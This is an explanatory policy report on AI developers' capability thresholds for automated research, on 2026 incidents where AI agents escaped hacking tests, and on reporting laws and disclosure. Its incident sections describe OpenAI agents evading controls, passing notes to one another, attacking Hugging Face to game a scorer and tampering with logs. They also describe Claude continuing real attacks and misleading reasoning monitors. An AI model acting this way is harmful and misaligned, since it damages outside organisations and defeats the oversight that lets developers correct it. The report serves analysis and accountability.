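The current or expected pace of progress must be at least twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at least twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified the last condition in July 2026, after people asked about a case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Progress would then be much faster than it would have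 been without AI, but no faster than before, and the company decided that this would not count.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that a doubling requires a much larger change in how fast researchers work. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows threefold, better methods must supply the other 27-fold gain. That is three years' worth of improvements in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal rate.

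Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, then labour has to grow by the square of the increase in discoveries, so two to three times the discoveries would take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because researchers will already have made the easier discoveries.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure, but this agreement is weak support. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to this kind of question. The square also rests on Cotra's simplifying assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. The direction of the argument is still sound, so a company would notice large changes in its daily work well before its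 overall progress had doubled.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration of Anthropic's model development directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw: internal data on training and computing power, benchmark scores of unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

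In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests into one number.

| What METR compared | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
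| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

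We can't tell from these numbers whether the pace has doubled, because 2 is well inside almost every range. That makes the threshold much harder to apply than the rule about a signal that returns on three nights, since an observatory can count nights. A precise-looking threshold is little help if nobody can measure the pace to within a third of its value.

Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR guesses that AI causes most of it, perhaps 80%, but calls this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.2 times the old rate. The actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. Read literally, Anthropic's policy requires the pace to be at least double both the old rate and the rate without AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compares the pace with the old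 rate and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. On METR's central figures, Anthropic would not have crossed it if the pace were compared with the rate without AI.

METR's estimate seems more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from the companies it evaluates. Still, METR had to work from Anthropic's data, whereas a second observatory can check a SETI detection by pointing its own receiver at the star.

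### The August report

Anthropic had already published its own estimate in August, in a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

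Both versions were accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader of the public one could easily have imagined 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

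### The threshold Anthropic expected to cross

Anthropic announced in the S-1 for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold. A company must file an S-1, which sets out the risks to investors, before it can sell shares to the American public. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's S-1.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
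| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". One day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

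A company can be sued for misleading investors in an S-1, which may be why the news came out there. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Companies have good reason to promise to act when they expect a model to reach a capability threshold, because test scores rise only after the research that produced the model is finished, and a company that waits for them will act late. The Declaration requires astronomers to wait for confirmation because an early announcement could be false and a distant signal will seldom become more dangerous in the meantime. In AI research, adding safeguards too late could be a worse mistake than acting on a false alarm.

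Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Still, the company has little obvious reason to declare a threshold met too early, although investors might welcome news of faster progress.

### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that automates research, it plans to:

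- finish ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves";
- assess systematically how Claude tends to behave, and test whether its methods for doing so can be fooled;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
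- publish risk reports on all this, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong case that even a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

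Some of the planned work began before November. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched the security projects. Zinner reports that after the announcement the company was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next regular one is due by February.

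In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither condition is easy to meet. Neither applies when a close rival takes fewer precautions, which is probably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

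Even Anthropic's duty to get an outside review may not apply yet. The company must arrange a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model, defined as one it has concluded crosses the threshold. But its November conclusion concerned a trend and future models. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but has no model to which the duty applies. METR's reviews show that Anthropic is willing to admit outsiders anyway.

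### Who confirms a crossing

Two Anthropic employees, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the company's final judgement. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if the company justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The Trust must also approve the choice of outside reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't overrule anyone. In its review of the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

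OpenAI's thresholds led to an open dispute in July 2026, after one of its models got out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the model's capabilities might already count as Critical under the cybersecurity part of OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI had rated its newest model only High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they didn't, the company needed to explain "how this threshold works". Under another possible reading, a model would have to demonstrate a more severe kind of break-in to be rated Critical. People with the same public text and basic facts therefore disagreed about whether the threshold had been met.

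OpenAI later concluded from test results and expert assessments of a newer model that it could not rule out Critical abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, named the model, then unreleased, as Astra and described more urgent work on monitoring and containing models throughout training. "Cannot rule out" is a better trigger for a safety rule than "has shown" because it requires the developer to act while the evidence is still unclear. SETI researchers rightly do the reverse, treating a signal as human or natural until they have ruled out every such explanation.

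*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists external evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and whether the model hides its abilities, but none for self-improvement. The article argues that independent bodies should decide when a company crosses a threshold, because companies lose money if they have to stop.

OpenAI once agreed to something close to that, for commercial reasons. Its contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, so OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft to dispute it. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the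 panel had verified one. In the announcement, they did not name the experts or say how the panel would recognise AGI.

The arrangement lasted in that form for about six months, until the companies revised their contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, so the panel no longer has its main question to decide. The arrangement is still a useful example because Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, was unwilling to let OpenAI alone decide whether the trigger had been met. The public has no such contract with a developer, and a safety threshold tempts the developer to declare too late rather than too early.

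### Why the promises keep changing

The most serious criticism of these frameworks is that developers write their own promises, judge whether the conditions have been met, and can change the text before they are. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, while the SETI Declaration has had three versions in 37 years. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice between February and July 2026, then announced in November that it had met the threshold.

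Other revisions came even closer to when they mattered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic said it made the change because the danger came mainly from large numbers of users, and a few employees able to steal a model would add little to it. That may be right, but outsiders would have found it easier to believe if Anthropic had said it a year earlier.

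OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had promised not to release any model above medium risk, but the new rules let it consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

One of the developers' two main reasons for keeping their promises open to revision is that nobody yet knows how to write good ones. In its first year, Anthropic found that testing every three months rushed its teams, that it could not measure the safety margin it had specified, and that an early threshold, for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, triggered safeguards that were not warranted. An organisation that could never correct such mistakes would keep following rules that protected nobody. The July change to the research threshold seems to be an honest correction of this kind, since it addressed a real ambiguity.

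The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the rest went on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful developers that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone. But Bostrom and colleagues concluded that a member should hold back, while Anthropic concludes that holding back alone achieves little. Restraint helps in METI unless someone else transmits, but an AI developer that holds back may also hand influence to a less careful rival.

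The argument from competition has some force, but every developer can use it, and each one that does makes it more persuasive for the others. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing a month later to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only together with other developers.

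Neither reason requires a company to change a rule without notice. Anthropic records every change and publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. A notice period of several months, with an exception for changes that make the rule stricter, would still let a company correct its mistakes, but would prevent it from moving a threshold just as one of its models was about to cross it.

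## AI agents that left their test environments, and the duty to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could hack when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack set off the dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during similar tests. These incidents show what the two companies did when their models caused harm that no capability threshold had covered.

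### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents got around the controls on a shared software service, used it to leave one another notes and reach the internet, and then broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. But the people who led the company's security response in early July either did not know about the notes or did not see why they mattered.

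On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed on 7 July, but by the next day agents were back on the internet.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the attack records. It then ran an openly available model on its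 own computers, and now advises other companies to have one ready before an attack.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in their own systems. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, so the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

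OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to learn that its own agents were responsible, and one more day to announce it. A law that sets a deadline for reporting after discovery would have shortened only that last day.

OpenAI (2026) first announced that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, later found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

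About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Others read the messages and declined, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. The agents mostly discussed the hardest tasks. Of the tasks they mentioned, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Redwood Research reports that three unpaid reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on the week of the attack and did not review OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The scope of their review also excluded the events in May and June, so OpenAI has given the only inside account of why the early warnings didn't stop the tests.

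### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

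Claude's instructions stated that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out. In one incident, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

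| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 9–13 July 2026 | January 2026, and three more cases from April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Anthropic, on 24 July and in August |
| When the developer told those affected | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July, and later for the fourth case |
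| First authority known to be involved | Law enforcement, told by Hugging Face by 16 July | The European Commission, by 31 July |

Anthropic's first count of three incidents was accurate for the records it had searched, but the search had overlooked a set of records that included the January incident. Staff came across the missing records in August while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

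Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test setup and not in Claude's behaviour. It cited Claude's repeated statements that the targets were simulated. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. It now thinks that Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that Claude pursued its task recklessly.

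The model that published the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5, was the most concerning. When researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the situation, it did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These figures may not predict behaviour outside a test, because this time the models were correct when they said they were in a simulation.

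Both companies published an account within days and had to correct it within weeks. SETI's rules would have required them to finish checking before they published. But the owner of a hacked system needs to change its passwords at once, regardless of why the agents broke in, so it makes sense to warn the victims immediately and explain the agents' behaviour later. The 2026 Declaration's duty to correct a mistaken report promptly would suit AI companies well.

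*OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute had also seen deceptive behaviour and harmful activity in its own tests of models from both companies.

### Which responses had the companies promised?

Few of the companies' promises covered these events. Their voluntary frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but these events involved things models had already done. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it added a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) only after the attack. It had also promised to assess dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and said in July that it would take its findings to the bodies that oversee that framework.

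OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to report serious incidents by signing the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists both companies among the signatories.

They improvised most of the rest. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also paused a major stage of training for its newest models and invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had made an announcement, and Claude's break-ins might otherwise still be unknown.

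Neither company's early account mentions telling a regulator. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions Hugging Face, the maker of the shared software and outside advisers. Anthropic's July post mentions Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of the site where Claude had published the package. These accounts suggest that telling an authority was not central to either response, though either company may have done so without mentioning it.

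On 27 June, a test continued because nobody had decided that it must stop. OpenAI has since adopted a rule much closer to a precommitted response. When its monitoring software raises one of the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets out in advance what triggers a response, who verifies the alert, what action follows and who must take it.

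The rule can work only if the software raises the alert. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company had expanded its monitoring after studying that attack. Anthropic tested some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on its three main incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled them too. To guard against a similar problem, the 2026 Declaration asks astronomers to confirm a signal with different instruments.

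Anthropic says it has also improved its monitoring, secured its test environments and set requirements for outside testing partners. It is establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. If it applies those criteria consistently, its next disclosure won't depend on a competitor disclosing first.

### The Commission's questions

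The European Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At that point it could only ask for their cooperation. Two days later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, gained the power to demand information and impose fines.

It used the first of these powers within weeks. On 9 September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first requests for information, whose recipients the Commission had not named. Drawing on a Euronews report, Constantin writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both received them after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests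 covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

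The companies may not have broken the AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers both companies' tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

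The lawyers' argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, and weaker for any model that was already on sale when the agents used it. The same article says the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That does not settle the matter, even though the tests involved Hugging Face's real servers, because the Act defines the phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these tests to leave the laboratory.

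The exclusion makes sense if experiments stay inside the laboratory, where an unfinished model can do little harm to the public, but these experiments didn't. The European Commission could therefore argue that the Act's purpose should prevail over its literal wording. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. A court might still hold that legislators have to close the gap themselves.

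### What the laws ask developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
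- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act uses much the same list but allows far less time. The EU's rules are broader.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
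|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of the four incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
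| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as death, grave harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. The Code is voluntary, so the fine in the table is for breaking the Act.

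SB 53 also gives large developers two duties that extend to models they never sell, and these apply even when nothing that happens in the laboratory counts as a critical safety incident. Developers must publish a framework that covers the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

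### Would OpenAI have had to report the attack?

Three of the four triggers for reporting under California's SB 53 clearly do not fit the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the law does not require a report for loss of control alone.

The fourth trigger might apply, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls and tampered with the logs of their own actions. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, since ExploitGym measures hacking ability. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue that this is different from deceiving OpenAI. OpenAI could also dispute that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though that would be hard after it described the attack as a "warning shot" about loss of control.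 The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a report would be required only if the research model was that large, though a cautious company would have reported the attack anyway.

The case for a report on Claude is weaker. The fourth trigger applies only if the model deceives its developer, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence from the company.

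New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it would probably have led to the same result as California's law, because its triggers are so similar. The broader version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording fits the attack much better, but the amended law dropped it.

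The EU's Code fits the event best, because a cyberattack carried out by an AI model is clearly a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Code applied, OpenAI had to report to the AI Office by 25 July. But if the research exclusion covers the test, there was no underlying legal duty to report. A signatory could still choose to report, and the Commission would then have had less reason to spend the autumn asking for information.

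A bill in the US Congress would leave the same gap. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of certain events, including a loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Read literally, the bill would not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack.

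Even when a law covers the event, it is unclear when the reporting period begins. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, but its responders had known since 27 June that agents in a hacking test were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other systems.

| Time allowed | Deadline if discovery was on 27 June | Deadline if discovery was on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 23 July |
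| 5 days (EU Code) | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

The earlier date is harder to defend legally, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face and the responders did not know how far the activity had gone. But it would have been far more useful. With a deadline of 72 hours or five days, someone senior would have had to decide more than a week before the attack whether the activity was reportable. Even if the regulator had done nothing with the report, a manager who had to sign it would have had a good reason to ask why the test was still running.

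Illinois's SB 315 may help with warnings that nobody passes on. The law takes effect in 2027 and, from 2028, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, whether or not they have noticed an incident. An auditor with access to the right records could ask why staff let a test continue after an alert like the one on 27 June, a question that METR and Redwood Research did not investigate. But the answer might come a year too late to help anyone the agents had attacked in the meantime.

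## Publishing or withholding a surprising AI capability

Reporting laws mostly cover harm that a model has already done. When a model shows a dangerous ability but hasn't harmed anyone, its developer largely decides whom to tell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all faced that decision in 2026. In one case the developer published the full attack, including working code, and in another the developer announced only that a weakness existed.

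### Telling the people who can fix it

People who find a flaw in software usually first tell whoever can repair it, allow a limited time for the repair, and then inform the public. Security specialists call this coordinated disclosure. The time limit gives the software's maker a reason to hurry. Wever did much the same when he gave the SETI@home team about three months before he published the overflow in their software.

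Google followed this custom in May 2026, when it caught hackers preparing an attack apparently built with AI. The hackers had found an unknown flaw in an open-source tool. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the developer, who fixed it before the hackers could exploit it on a large scale (Quartz, 2026). The public learned about the attack but wasn't told which tool was affected.

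The custom is one way of handling an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to help people who can work out the details. A developer that announces a weakness without the method avoids the data hazard but accepts the idea hazard.

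### The model Anthropic kept off the market

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so other developers would probably reach the same ability as their models improved.

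Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and its competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

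Anthropic described three flaws in its announcement, all of which the software's maintainers had already repaired. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string calculated from the text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written those exact words by 7 April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

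Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the invite-only release of Claude Mythos Preview a departure from how companies had released such models. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling. OpenAI dismissed the restriction as "fear-based marketing", but later limited access to its own hacking model, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. OpenAI's suspicion was reasonable, since a company may profit from a reputation for products too powerful to sell. But the flaws that the model found and software maintainers repaired are good evidence that its ability was real, because the maintainers could check them.

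Restricting a model only delays others from getting similar capabilities. Anthropic estimated that Chinese developers were about 12 months behind, eWeek reports. The hackers Google caught in May appear to have been using an AI model already, judging by the excessive explanatory comments and invented severity rating in their code (Axios, *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026). Limiting who can use a model also doesn't make it safer in the developer's own tests. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package during one of them.

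Anthropic widened access on 6 October, six months after the announcement. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer of the filters that block hacking requests. Anthropic still chooses who qualifies, so a hospital or volunteer programmer it rejects has to wait for someone else to find the flaws. In April, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this work.

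### Results that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published

Mathematical results about encryption are harder to handle, because often no single company can issue a fix. The developers mostly published them anyway. In July, Anthropic released full details and demonstration code for an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview worked on the attack largely alone for about 60 hours. The attack cut the effort needed to break the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew their proposal.

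HAWK was still a candidate in a competition held by NIST, the US standards institute, so few people can have relied on it. Such competitions are meant to find flaws before anyone relies on the candidates. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Anthropic also published an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, and said that neither result had any immediate effect on systems in use.

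The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October sounded more alarming. The hypothesis concerns problems in which *n* true-or-false variables must together satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that every method needs exponential time in the worst case. Modern encryption also relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, though not directly on this hypothesis.

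*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic dates its core algorithm to 16 October, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their results on 26 October. Anthropic therefore published ten days after the discovery. OpenAI released its manuscript with a proof in Lean, so a computer had checked the logic before the announcement. Outside experts, including the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, were still examining the result the next day, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026).

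Neither algorithm could help an attacker. Anthropic's is faster than trying every combination only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every combination unless a problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. OpenAI's paper doesn't state this limit. An outsider could calculate it because OpenAI had published the algorithm, and the calculation is much more reassuring than a company's word.

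A harmless result can contribute to a more dangerous one. By the end of November, the refutation had led to slightly faster theoretical attacks on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards. Nobody has turned these into a practical attack. But a developer deciding whether to publish has to consider what other people, or their AI systems, might build on the result within weeks.

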